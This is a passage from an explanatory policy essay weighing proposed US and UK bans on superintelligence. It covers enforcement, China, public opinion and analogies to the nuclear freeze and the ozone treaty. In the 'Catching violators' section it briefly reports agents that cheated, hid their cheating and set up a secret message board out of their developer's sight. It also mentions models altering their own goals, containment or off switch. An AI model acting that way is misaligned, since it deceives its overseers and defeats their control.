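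The sharpest division may be inside the Republican Party, where Trump and Sacks call the danger a hoax while Bannon and Hawley want to restrain the companies. These conflicting cues to Republican voters could slow a split like the one over climate change. But Trump has far more influence over those voters than Bannon does, and Congress hasn't yet voted on a superintelligence ban, so no Republican legislator has had to choose publicly between Trump's position and Bannon's.

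## Why proposals are called unrealistic

Critics who call a superintelligence ban unrealistic often confuse technical and political infeasibility. A ban is technically infeasible if it would fail even after governments adopted it, for example because nobody could detect violations. It is politically infeasible if governments won't adopt it. Supporters have reason to rewrite the law if it has a technical flaw, but to persuade people, compromise or wait if the obstacle is political opposition.

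Some researchers deliberately separate the question of whether a plan would work from whether a government would adopt it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes scenarios about the future of AI, said on a Lawfare podcast that one of his scenarios "sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". He thinks many ambitious plans turn out to be unworkable when someone works through them in detail, and the assumption lets him look for those problems without first predicting an election. Because of that assumption, the scenario is not evidence that any government would follow the plan.

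### Writing a definition

Criminal laws have to make clear in advance what they forbid. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that ordinary people can't understand, and defendants facing up to 20 years in prison under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would surely challenge it on that ground.

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the sponsors' own description of today's models would make those models illegal under the bill. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, relying instead on a list of "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Lawyers could debate whether the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly", but Schlangen points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

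The ban also covers possession, so it would seem to apply to anyone who has downloaded a capable enough model. Because it punishes recklessness, prosecutors would only have to show that developers knowingly ignored a serious risk of building something illegal, not that they meant to build it. Developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it.

Most of this criticism is about drafting, and Congress has written workable laws about things that are hard to define. Since 1986, federal law has treated a drug "substantially similar" to a banned one as if it were banned. In 2015, the Supreme Court said the law raised less concern about vagueness because prosecutors must prove what the defendant knew. The Act's sponsors could copy that requirement and delete "automate".

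They could also avoid defining superintelligence. Under Anthony Aguirre's wording, which Marcus recommends, developers could keep building narrow tools, as well as systems well below the current frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. They would have to show that they can control anything more powerful. A prosecutor would then need to prove only that a company had no approval, though somebody would still have to measure the frontier.

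The bill's pause avoids the problem in another way, by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. This measure is precise, but a fixed threshold goes out of date. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years (1.25 × 10^24), well below the threshold. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the pause would then apply to more and more developers.

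The objection is therefore strong against the text that Sanders and Casar introduced, but much weaker against the idea of a legal limit.

### Recursive self-improvement as a narrower target

In recursive self-improvement, or RSI, each AI system builds a better successor, possibly faster each time. If the first round took a year and each later round took two-thirds as long as the one before, the total time would stay below three years, no matter how many rounds there were (1 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 3). The need for chips, electricity and experiments would eventually slow the cycle, but nobody knows whether that would happen before or after it produced superintelligence.

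Casar posted "Ban RSI" on November 6, 2026, the day after METR published its estimate. Days later, according to Reason, he said on the podcast *Machine Gods* that Congress should make his "skinny bill" a priority in 2027. He wants to stop RSI until people have better control of the situation, so this ban would be conditional, unlike the Act's permanent ban on superintelligence.

Banning an activity such as recursive self-improvement (RSI) would spare regulators from having to compare a machine with a human, but RSI is a matter of degree. Engineers already use AI to write code for the next model, while at the other extreme no person would be involved. When the interviewer asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the Act, which doesn't define RSI.

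Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is meant to be more specific. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, it would ban RSI and any model that on its own changes its basic goals, its containment or its off switch. Developers could resume such work once the government had set up safeguards and an agency had approved it. Khanna had released only a summary by late September, so the final wording may differ. If the ban depends on whether a model acts "on its own", a company could perhaps avoid it by having an employee approve each step without properly checking it.

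### Catching violators

A company could break a ban without releasing anything. Training happens inside closed buildings, and research on self-improvement looks a lot like ordinary programming. Even the developer may not know what its systems are doing. More than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face incident and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios. According to a *Washington Post* account quoted by Common Dreams, they also set up a secret message board, and OpenAI worked out what had happened only after the attack was over. If a company with access to its own records missed this, a visiting inspector could miss it too.

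Khanna would make the inspectors permanent. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to a new federal agency, which would license training and deployment and regulate the advanced chips that labs use. Employees who disabled kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before release, which would give insurers a financial reason to look for problems the auditors missed.

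The equipment is easier to find than the software. Training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on them. An enforcer could start by checking chip sales and electricity use, then send inspectors wherever the figures were inconsistent.

A large secret project would also need many people to keep quiet. If 200 employees know about it and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 87 percent (1 − 0.99^200). This is only an illustration, since real employees influence one another. Still, some staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind already support the ban publicly.

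A ban on the largest American training runs looks enforceable for now. Enforcement would get harder as training becomes cheaper, and nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have copied it.

### China

An American law can't stop a Chinese company. If China went on to build superintelligence, the United States would have given up its lead without removing the danger. People who take the danger seriously can also make this argument, since anyone who thinks superintelligence would give its owner enormous power has more reason to worry about who gets it first. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

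The sponsors reply that the Act includes a foreign policy. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *We Should Treat AI as We Treat Biochemical and Nuclear Weapons*, Casar compared it to Cold War controls on nuclear weapons, which combined domestic rules with diplomacy toward allies and adversaries. The bill would add export controls on hardware and knowledge that could help others develop superintelligence. Sanders told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", was smart enough to negotiate a nuclear treaty with the communist Mikhail Gorbachev, and that "we can do that again now".

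The comparison shows that rivals can reach an agreement without liking or trusting each other, although missiles are easier to count than software. Whether the comparison applies depends on what each side thinks would happen if it won. The table gives made-up values for the United States, and higher values are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **U.S. holds back** | 3 | 0 |
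| **U.S. races** | 4 if winning is safe, 2 if the winner may lose control | 1 |

If winning is safe, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma when both sides face it. But if the winner may lose control, the United States does best by holding back when China does too. With these values, it should hold back if it thinks China is more than 50 percent likely to do so. Inspections help because they can raise that chance. Trump's claim that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" fits the first case, and Sanders's warnings fit the second. Part of the disagreement about China is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence is.

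Trump also said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If so, it could pause briefly while it negotiated and still be ahead, but a permanent ban would eventually erase any lead. The Act is open to this objection because its domestic ban would apply even if China didn't accept one. Congress could address this by delaying the permanent ban until other countries agreed to similar rules, which would also satisfy people like Demis Hassabis who object only to a unilateral pause.

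### The lost benefits

Superintelligence might cure diseases that people can't, so delaying it could lead to deaths. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and extinction would kill about 8 billion. Even on the very generous assumption that superintelligence would prevent all deaths from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million ÷ 8 billion).

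Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent, and thinks another year of safety research would lower it to 9 percent, should accept a one-year delay, but someone who puts the whole risk at half a percent shouldn't. A permanent ban is harder to justify because the losses from delay keep growing. After 20 years, it would need to have prevented a 15 percent chance of extinction to be worthwhile.

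This calculation leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet. In a 2003 article, Nick Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years if all potential future lives counted. Few voters or legislators reason on that scale, but many people would give future generations some weight, and giving them any weight favors more caution.

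A better reply for a general audience is that many of the benefits don't require superintelligence. Casar said he was excited about "medical breakthroughs" from AI that the bill would leave alone. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, found that 83 percent considered curing diseases a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, while only 58 percent considered ending disease, aging and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI. But this reply works better for Aguirre's wording than for the Act, because the Act's pause and precursor traits would also delay expert-level systems.

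### Votes in Congress

The Act has little chance of becoming law soon. Cappelletti wrote that lawmakers had struggled to agree even on less sweeping AI rules. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump would presumably veto this one, so the sponsors would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The bill also expires when the current Congress ends in January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

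Supporters face similar odds in Britain. The Labour member of Parliament Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill drafted by ControlAI. But it is a private member's bill, meaning it doesn't come from the government, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

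Forecasts like these are usually right, but they apply to one legislature at a time. In 1987, members of Congress introduced the Brady Bill, which required background checks for handgun buyers, and it became law in 1993 under a different president. Sponsors can also narrow a bill until it passes, as Casar hopes to do.

### When expecting failure causes it

Predicting that a bill will fail can help make it fail. A legislator who supports a ban but expects it to lose has little reason to spend time on it or annoy donors. Each legislator who doesn't back the bill makes it look weaker to the others.

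In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how people's willingness to act can depend on how many others have already acted. Imagine 100 legislators. The first will back a bill even if nobody else does, the second needs to see one supporter, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first one's support brings in the second, then the third, until all 100 back the bill. Now suppose the second legislator needs two supporters instead of one. Nobody follows the first, and the bill has only one supporter. The two groups hold almost identical opinions, so a bill's lack of supporters can be poor evidence of what legislators privately think of it.

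Opponents can exploit this by making it politically riskier to go first. The super PAC Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator. Bores told The Ezra Klein Show that his opponents wanted to hurt him so badly that politicians would "run in the other direction" when anyone proposed AI regulation. This is a candidate's account of his opponents, though he said they had stated the goal themselves.

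Pessimism about the Act is not always self-fulfilling. Many legislators would vote against the Act even if they thought it was popular, and a group with limited money may be right to spend it on a bill that can pass this year.

Many people similarly want limits on superhuman AI but expect it to be developed. A Bryson Gillette survey from September 29 to October 5, 2025, defined superhuman AI as significantly better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Thirty percent of respondents said it should never be developed, and another 34 percent said it should be developed only after someone confirms that it can be controlled and made safe. But 67 percent expected it to be developed, 23 percent expected something to prevent it, and the rest weren't sure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman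 AI* (2025), about half of respondents thought companies would develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards".

These majorities may overlap only partly, but at least 31 percent of respondents must have both wanted limits and expected superhuman AI (64 + 67 − 100). Some of them were consistent, because a person can want developers to prove that a system is safe and expect them to succeed.

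Bryson Gillette also tested how much respondents knew about what AI could already do:

| Knowledge of AI's abilities | Never develop it, or only once it is safe | Expect it to be developed | Expect it to be prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 72% | 77% | 15% |
| Moderate | 64% | 66% | 24% |
| Low | 49% | 54% | 31% |

In the survey, the people who knew the most were the most likely to want limits and the least likely to expect anything to stop superhuman AI. If expecting failure made people stop supporting limits, this group might have been the least likely to want them. Expecting failure could still discourage people from calling a representative or joining a campaign, which the survey didn't measure.

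### Misjudging what others want

A legislator's forecast also depends on what they think voters want, and politicians can be badly wrong about that. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) reports surveys from 2012 and 2014 that asked 3,765 state-level politicians how many of their constituents supported particular policies. Compared with estimates of actual opinion on nine issues, politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. Broockman and Skovron attributed much of the error to Republicans.

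Ordinary people also misjudge how many others support a policy. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 adults to guess what share of Americans supported four climate policies. Separate national polls found that between 66 and 80 percent supported each policy, but the average guesses were only 37 to 43 percent. For example, 67 percent favored a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with the money returned through tax breaks, while the average guess was about 37 percent. Republicans guessed lower than Democrats, but both groups guessed below half.

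People tend to hedge toward 50 percent when they estimate proportions, which would make any large majority look smaller, but this can't fully explain guesses well below 50. Wording doesn't explain the gap either, because Sparkman and colleagues described the policies exactly as the pollsters had.

Psychologists call this kind of shared mistake pluralistic ignorance. Frantz (2022) connected the misperception with the country's slow and fragmented progress on climate policy in *To create serious movement on climate change, we must dispel the myth*, a commentary on the study. But a week before the study came out, President Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. The misperception evidently didn't prevent legislation, at least for a party that could pass it alone.

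The causes are less clear. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) considers whether opponents of climate policy mostly associate with each other and so rarely meet supporters, and whether the media give too much attention to negative views. It also points out that supporters who mostly know other supporters should overestimate support. Sparkman and colleagues suggest that perceptions may lag behind when opinion has changed recently but the law hasn't, which could easily be the situation with AI in 2026.

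Comparable research on AI is hard to find. In one survey that comes close, the Future of Life Institute asked people whether superhuman AI would be built, but not how many other Americans wanted to prevent it. It also isn't safe to assume that politicians underestimate support for a ban, because the bias Broockman and Skovron found was toward conservative positions, and restricting AI isn't clearly liberal or conservative.

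A study of whether congressional aides misjudge public support would need a measure of actual support to compare their guesses with. The AI Policy Institute found 63 percent support for a temporary ban when the alternative was no regulation, but 21 percent when the alternative was mandatory standards. An aide who guessed 40 percent would be underestimating support by the first measure and overestimating it by the second. Researchers could ask aides to predict the answers to both questions, worded exactly as voters saw them. Campaigners who tell legislators that most Americans want a ban may also be creating a misperception.

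### Radical flanks

A proposal that can't pass may still help a milder one. In the 1980s, the sociologist Herbert Haines found that donations to moderate civil rights groups had increased in the 1960s as militant Black activists became more prominent. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect. The effect is negative when radicals make the whole movement look unreasonable.

Historical cases can't easily show which group influenced the other, so *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) used two online experiments with a total of 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group. Its agenda was either to improve conditions on factory farms or to end all human use of animals for food. Its tactics were either peaceful marches or actions such as blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks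 in blood. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

| Average support for the moderate group | First group marched peacefully | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| First group had a moderate agenda | 4.90 | 5.32 |
| First group had a radical agenda | 5.12 | 5.17 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group, apparently because its methods looked milder by comparison. In the second experiment, on climate groups, support also rose, from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale. A radical agenda had no clear effect on support.

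That matters for superintelligence because Sanders and Casar have a radical agenda and ordinary tactics. The closest comparison in the table is between 4.90 and 5.12, a difference of 0.22. With roughly 280 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.28, so the true difference could be zero or as large as the effect of tactics. A small group called Stop AI has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, which is closer to the tactics that helped the moderates in the experiments, but most voters have probably never heard of the group.

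Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design also favored a positive effect, because people read about the two groups back to back. If more time had passed between the two descriptions, readers might have mixed the groups up. In politics, opponents can also deliberately link a moderate group to a radical one.

In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to agree to a request after refusing a larger one. They asked students to take a group of juvenile delinquents to the zoo for two hours, and 17 percent agreed. They asked other students first to counsel delinquents for two hours a week for at least two years. Everyone refused, but 50 percent then agreed to the zoo trip. The effect disappeared when a different person made the second request, which suggests that students were responding to what looked like a concession. If that carries over to legislation,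 the Act would help Casar's own skinny bill more than it would help anyone else's proposal for mandatory standards.

### Whether the ban has helped mandatory standards

There is little evidence so far that Sanders and Casar's Act has increased support for mandatory standards. The AI Policy Institute found overwhelming support for such standards over no regulation in June 2026, almost three months before they announced the bill. Earlier calls for a pause might have contributed to that support, but the Act couldn't have.

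Several milder proposals also came too early to be a response to the Act. Paul, Weiss' *Recursive Self-Improvement and the Road to Superintelligence* lists two that preceded it: a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", from 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies, and legislation from Representative Ted Lieu on keeping humans in control of AI. On the day the Act was announced, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal agency would publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, so they must have been working on it beforehand. The year's AI incidents probably encouraged both the Act and the milder proposals.

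Some of the reactions look like a radical flank effect. Marcus and Brendan Steinhauser both argued for something more moderate by contrasting it with the ban, which may have made an AI agency seem more reasonable to people who had never considered one. But Marcus had already asked the Senate for such an agency in 2023.

On September 23, Khanna called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Within a week he had announced a bill with its own ban on self-improving AI. He said he had based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop superintelligence altogether. The Act may have made a conditional ban seem less extreme to him, or he may already have been planning one.

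Researchers could test the effect on voters fairly cheaply by telling a random half of a sample about the Act, then asking everyone whether they support mandatory standards. They should also vary whether people learn that Sanders is a sponsor, since his name might make Republicans less willing to accept even the standards. In Congress, the best test may be whether Republicans sign on to the skinny bill, but they could also do so because METR's estimate alarmed them.

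## Nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

Late in 1987 the United States signed two treaties about dangers whose harm had not fully occurred. The Montreal Protocol of September limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. Campaigners had warned about both dangers for years. Opponents had called them alarmists and suspected some in each campaign of working for the Soviet Union.

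### A freeze on nuclear weapons

Peace groups in the late 1970s wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the arms researcher Randall Forsberg told them in December 1979 that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop. Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in 1980, proposed a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Facing South (1982) explained that the proposal was deliberately simple and left the harder question of how to reverse the arms race for later negotiations. An organizer interviewed for GBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* recalled that activists first called the idea a "moratorium" but switched to "freeze" because it was a better term.

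The campaigners predicted that the arms race could end in a nuclear war. In a 1981 Gallup poll, 70 percent of Americans already considered such a war a real possibility (Cortright, 2022, *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*). Reagan's officials tried to reassure the public that people could survive one. A Defense Department official recommended digging a hole and covering it with doors and dirt, and said everyone would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around" (Overpeck, 2012, *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'*).

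The freeze did very well in referendums. In November 1980 it won in 59 of the 62 Massachusetts towns that voted on it. It passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Reagan carried the same day (Maar, *A Force to be Reckoned With*). In the fall of 1982 it won in nine of the ten states that voted on it, with more than 11 million votes in all (Roach and Tullos (1983), *The Freeze Down South*). These votes were largely symbolic. New Jersey's ballot, reproduced in Macmillan's *Documents 28.2 and 28.3 The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, stated that the referendum was non-binding and that the state would send the result to the president and Congress.

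Five polls in 1983 found that, on average, 72 percent of Americans supported a nuclear freeze and 20 percent opposed it. But Overpeck notes that in 1982, about as many people doubted that the Soviet Union would honor a freeze as supported one. Many Americans evidently wanted a freeze even though they expected the Soviet Union to break it.

### The charge that it served Moscow

Reagan said in October 1982 that people "who want the weakening of America" had inspired the freeze movement and were manipulating honest people. In November he said that foreign agents had helped start it. Asked for evidence, he cited two *Reader's Digest* articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman replied that FBI and CIA officials had found no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated the movement, and an FBI report declassified in March 1983 reached the same conclusion.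 Reagan kept insisting that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had proposed the freeze first, but Maar points out that President Lyndon Johnson had suggested one in the 1960s.

White House staff privately took the movement more seriously. An April 1982 memo that Maar found in Reagan's archives advised against deriding freeze supporters, because their beliefs might be "strongly rooted in the morals of the argument". Another aide argued that the administration had to adopt the campaign's language to win over any of its supporters.

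Reagan also thought the Soviet Union was ahead in some weapons, and he objected that a freeze would make its advantage permanent. Experts could argue about that by comparing numbers of missiles, without asking who had started the campaign or why.

### Congress

The House of Representatives first voted on the freeze on August 5, 1982. It chose a Reagan-backed alternative by 204 to 202 after the White House called or wrote to virtually every wavering member, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November*. The alternative also used the word "freeze", but it would have frozen forces only after both sides had sharply reduced them to equal levels (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

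In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149 (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*). Its supporters had accepted so many amendments that Cortright calls the text "muddled and contradictory". It called for negotiators to pursue an immediate freeze and also to decide when and how to achieve one. Reagan called it "greatly improved" but still rejected it (Reagan Library, 1983). That October the Senate set aside a freeze amendment by 58 to 40 (Voteview). The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan won 49 states in that year's election.

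The nuclear freeze had 72 percent support but never became law, and Reagan, who opposed it, won the 1984 election in a landslide. Voters who liked the freeze had other reasons to vote for him, and by then he sounded much less like he wanted an arms race.

### What *The Day After* changed

About 100 million people watched *The Day After* on ABC on November 20, 1983. The film shows a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and the misery of the survivors. Conservatives and nuclear freeze groups both expected it to change people's minds. Conservatives attacked it before most of them had seen it. The preacher Jerry Falwell demanded airtime to reply, and the publisher of *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Freeze groups organized viewing parties to attract recruits.

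The television film *The Day After* mostly didn't change viewers' opinions about nuclear war. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) describes a telephone survey of 510 people earlier on the evening of the broadcast and 418 people after the film. Support for a mutual freeze stayed the same, as did estimates of how likely and how severe a nuclear war would be. The one clear change favored Reagan. The share of people who declined to say whether Reagan or his Democratic rival, Walter Mondale, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47 percent before the film to 58 percent after it. The published version, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. Secretary of State George Shultz's defense of Reagan's policies on ABC right after the film may also have helped.

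Interviews on the same night would miss a slower change, but a later follow-up found much the same. Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, surveyed 370 students eight days before the film and again ten days after it. Only those who watched it became significantly more anxious about nuclear war, and their attitudes to arms control didn't significantly change.

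In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies of public attitudes, including over a dozen on the film. People thought more about nuclear war after the broadcast, whether or not they had watched it, but the effect faded after several weeks. None of the studies found a measurable change in policy preferences. Fiske gives two good reasons for this. About 77 percent of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, so there was little room for an increase, and the film didn't discuss policy.

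Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, objected that polls about policy had missed the film's real effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterward, and found that people became more willing to take part in antinuclear activities but felt less able to make a difference. People may not act on such intentions, however, and Fiske found that those who did contact antinuclear groups mainly wanted information.

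Trippenbach and colleagues cite the film as an example of fiction raising concern about extinction. These studies support their claim about concern, but suggest that a similar film about AI would do less to increase support for a ban than to raise concern.

### Whether the movement changed Reagan

Reagan's policy did change. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, nearly 2,700 in total. In 1991 the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) also cut long-range weapons. Historians disagree about how much the freeze campaign contributed to these changes.

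Wittner thinks the peace movement had a great deal to do with Reagan's shift on nuclear arms, and his best evidence is the timing. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement that earlier presidents negotiated. In April 1982, a month after senators announced a freeze resolution, he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the fall of 1983 he told a startled Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* quotes the conservative activist Terry Dolan complaining that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration". Cortright adds that members of Congress, under pressure from voters, demanded progress in the arms talks.

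*Dreams for a Decade* credits activists with helping to end the Cold War. In a review of the book, Griffith (2025) replies that Reagan never adopted their goals. He wanted to eliminate medium-range missiles rather than freeze them, and he put hundreds of new ones in Western Europe despite the protests. Those missiles gave him something to trade. In November 1981, Reagan had proposed eliminating both sides' missiles, before the freeze movement became a national force in the United States but after huge protests in Europe. Griffith's argument is therefore stronger against the American movement than the European one.

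Other explanations focus on Reagan himself. Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* reviews a book by Beth Fischer, who argues that he had a genuine change of heart in late 1983. She attributes this partly to a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war, a NATO exercise that alarmed the Soviets and the film *The Day After*. The reviewer thinks Reagan had planned all along to negotiate once the United States was stronger. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film left him "greatly depressed". But Overpeck notes that he responded by speeding up missile defense research and kept sending missiles to Europe, so the film had no immediate effect on his foreign policy.

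The White House memos are strong evidence that the campaign changed what Reagan said. Its influence on the treaties is much less certain, because the treaties also required a Soviet leader willing to accept deep cuts and inspections, and Gorbachev didn't take power until 1985. Gorbachev said he had absorbed the demands of antiwar movements into his thinking, though he was also trying to rescue a failing economy.

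### How AI compares with nuclear weapons

Sanders cites Reagan and Gorbachev as a model for a treaty on superintelligence, but the two cases differ in several ways, most obviously in prior experience. Everyone who argued about the nuclear freeze knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Nobody has seen a superintelligent system, and the Hugging Face incident was minor compared with Hiroshima.

Governments could also monitor nuclear weapons from a distance, using seismographs to detect underground tests and satellites to count missile silos. The INF Treaty added on-site inspections, and for years each side kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. Governments could put inspectors in chip factories and data centers in the same way. But an inspector can tell from a missile's range whether it is legal, while the same chips can run a legal AI system or train an illegal one.

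Advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, has few producers. The two superpowers owned nearly all the world's nuclear warheads, and today a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most advanced models. But private companies own these models and earn money from them, whereas the INF Treaty didn't require anyone to give up a profitable consumer product.

The treaties also let both countries keep thousands of warheads, so neither had to find a substitute for nuclear deterrence. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the strategic arms talks laid the basis for agreements that supported American military primacy. A superintelligence ban would require each country to give up the most powerful version of the technology. Sanders's precedent is therefore stronger evidence that rivals can verify limits than that they would accept a ban.

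Such limits also don't always last. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

### The ozone hypothesis

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, the gases then used in many spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. CFCs are safe to breathe in small amounts because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing removes them from the lower atmosphere. Molina and Rowland reasoned that CFCs would slowly rise into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine atoms. Each atom would then destroy ozone in two steps:

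1. Chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
2. The new molecule meets a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom survives, so it can go on to destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the ozone layer, with a possible range of 2 to 20 percent.

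The industry pointed out that nobody had measured any ozone loss. DuPont, the largest producer, argued that governments shouldn't act on an unproven theory, and its chairman reportedly called the theory "a science fiction tale". The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* reportedly speculated that Rowland was a KGB agent out to destroy capitalism. The complaint about proof had some merit, because although the chemistry worked in the laboratory, the forecasts depended on dozens of reactions that scientists had measured poorly. The academy raised its estimate of ozone loss to about 16 percent in 1979, then cut it to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984.

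DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. In March 1988, six months after governments had agreed to limit CFCs, the company announced that it would phase them out. AI companies have made similar promises to halt development if their systems become too dangerous. Such a promise does little to constrain a company if the company itself decides when the evidence is good enough.

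### Limits that came before proof

American consumers acted first, and aerosol sales fell in the mid-1970s as people switched to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. In 1975 the maker of Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and Oregon passed a ban. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in nearly all sprays, exempting products such as asthma inhalers. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar rules.

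| Date | State of the evidence | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | A hypothesis, with no measured loss | None |
| 1978 | Forecasts of future loss, still no clear measurement | The United States bans most CFC sprays |
| March 1985 | Forecasts have fallen to 2–4% | Countries sign the Vienna Convention, which requires cooperation but no cuts |
| May 1985 | British scientists report that springtime ozone over Antarctica has fallen by more than 30% | No new limits |
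| September 1987 | Scientists still dispute the cause of the Antarctic hole | Montreal Protocol: industrial countries must halve CFC use by the end of the century |
| March 1988 | An international panel blames the hole mainly on CFCs and related chemicals | DuPont promises a phase-out |
| 1990 | Broad agreement on the cause | Countries agree to end CFC production by 2000 |

Governments committed themselves to halving CFC use before they knew whether CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. No model had predicted the hole, and in 1987 some scientists still thought that winds or solar activity had caused it. Aircraft were flying through it to find the cause while diplomats finished the Montreal Protocol. The negotiators deliberately based the treaty on forecasts of global ozone loss instead of on the hole, although the hole made the danger look real to the public.

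They also made the treaty easy to change. Regular scientific reviews let countries tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty, as they did in 1990. A law on AI could use the same design, with modest limits at first and a schedule for reviewing them.

Reagan supported the Montreal Protocol, although he disliked regulation and his interior secretary had reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. Economists in his administration had estimated that preventing skin cancer deaths would be worth far more to Americans than replacing CFCs would cost. The Senate approved the treaty by 83 to 0.

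### Substitutes

Replacing CFCs in sprays was easy, because propane, butane and hand pumps worked and were often cheaper. Replacing them in refrigerators was harder. DuPont began looking for alternative coolants in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. So some substitutes didn't exist yet when governments signed the treaty, and the prospect of limits gave companies a reason to finish developing them.

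DuPont could also afford to give up CFCs. It made about a quarter of the world's supply, but CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it expected to sell the replacements. American producers had already lost the spray can market at home, and they preferred worldwide limits to more American rules that wouldn't apply to their European competitors. The companies' self-interest probably made the treaty possible.

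The protocol restricted members' trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join offered little advantage. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch to alternatives. Every country eventually joined, including China, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

### How AI compares with ozone

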